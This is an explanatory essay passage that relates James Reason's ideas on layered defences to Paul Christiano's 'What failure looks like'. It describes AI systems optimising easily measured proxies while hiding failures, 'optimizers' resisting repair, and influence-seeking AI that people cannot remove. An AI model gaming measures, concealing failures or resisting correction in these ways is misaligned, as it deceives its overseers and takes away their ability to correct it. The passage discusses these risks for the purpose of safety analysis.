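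A backup can also hide the problem it protects against. If the waterworks' sensor shuts off the pump every time the controller gives too high a dose, the water stays safe, and staff may not notice that the controller is faulty. They would then believe they had four working defences when they had three. Reason warned that elaborate defences make a system harder for its operators to understand. Backups help less when they run the same software as the system they replace. People may also stop practising the manual methods they would need in an emergency.

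Whether backups and safety margins can prevent a catastrophe depends on how separate they are and how often people test them. An electricity company can test its backup control room by running from it for a day. Nobody can switch off all of a country's AI-written software to see what still works, so people mostly have to judge whether the country's backups would be enough.

### Christiano's first scenario

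People can also ruin a defence while making it look better. Reason writes that in the late nineteenth century, British naval officers won promotion by having the shiniest ships. Crews took heavy watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept water out.

The first scenario in *What failure looks like* describes a similar process across a whole society. Christiano distinguishes goals that people can measure quickly from goals that they can't. For example, police can try to reduce the number of reported crimes or to prevent crime. An AI system can learn to reduce reports by trial and error, but preventing crime requires understanding what is happening and why. As AI gets better at improving whatever people measure, law enforcement could end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints, while citizens report feeling safer.

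Christiano suggests that people would notice such problems and choose better measures for a while, but that society would eventually become too complicated for human reasoning to correct it this way. People would get richer for a time, so even experts would disagree about whether things were going well, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. A country that tried to slow down would fall behind economically and militarily.

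Christiano also wrote that attempts to repair the situation would meet opposition from "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals", so this catastrophe may involve persistent goals even though it starts with systems that only do what their measures reward. A commenter on the post quotes a later remark in which Christiano counts the catastrophic versions of this scenario as a form of power-seeking by misaligned AI, and calls such power-seeking the main way the problem becomes permanent. On that reading, misleading measures would create the problem, and AI systems with their own goals would prevent people from fixing it.

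Another commenter, Tobias Baumann, doubted that AI would make the problem worse. He argued that organisations have always pursued what is easy to measure, and that a more general AI should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong, not a necessary feature of AI.

His second scenario, in which AI systems seek influence, includes a chain of failures that could look like an ordinary accident at first. The key difference, he wrote, is that people would be left with powerful systems they probably could not get rid of. After a disaster caused only by mistakes, nothing would be trying to stop the survivors from rebuilding. The fourth premise therefore holds only if the initial damage is too severe to recover from or people cannot undo the mistake. Releasing a dangerous AI system because of a faulty safety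 assessment could be such a mistake, but the released system might then have a persistent goal, even if none of the systems that produced the assessment did.
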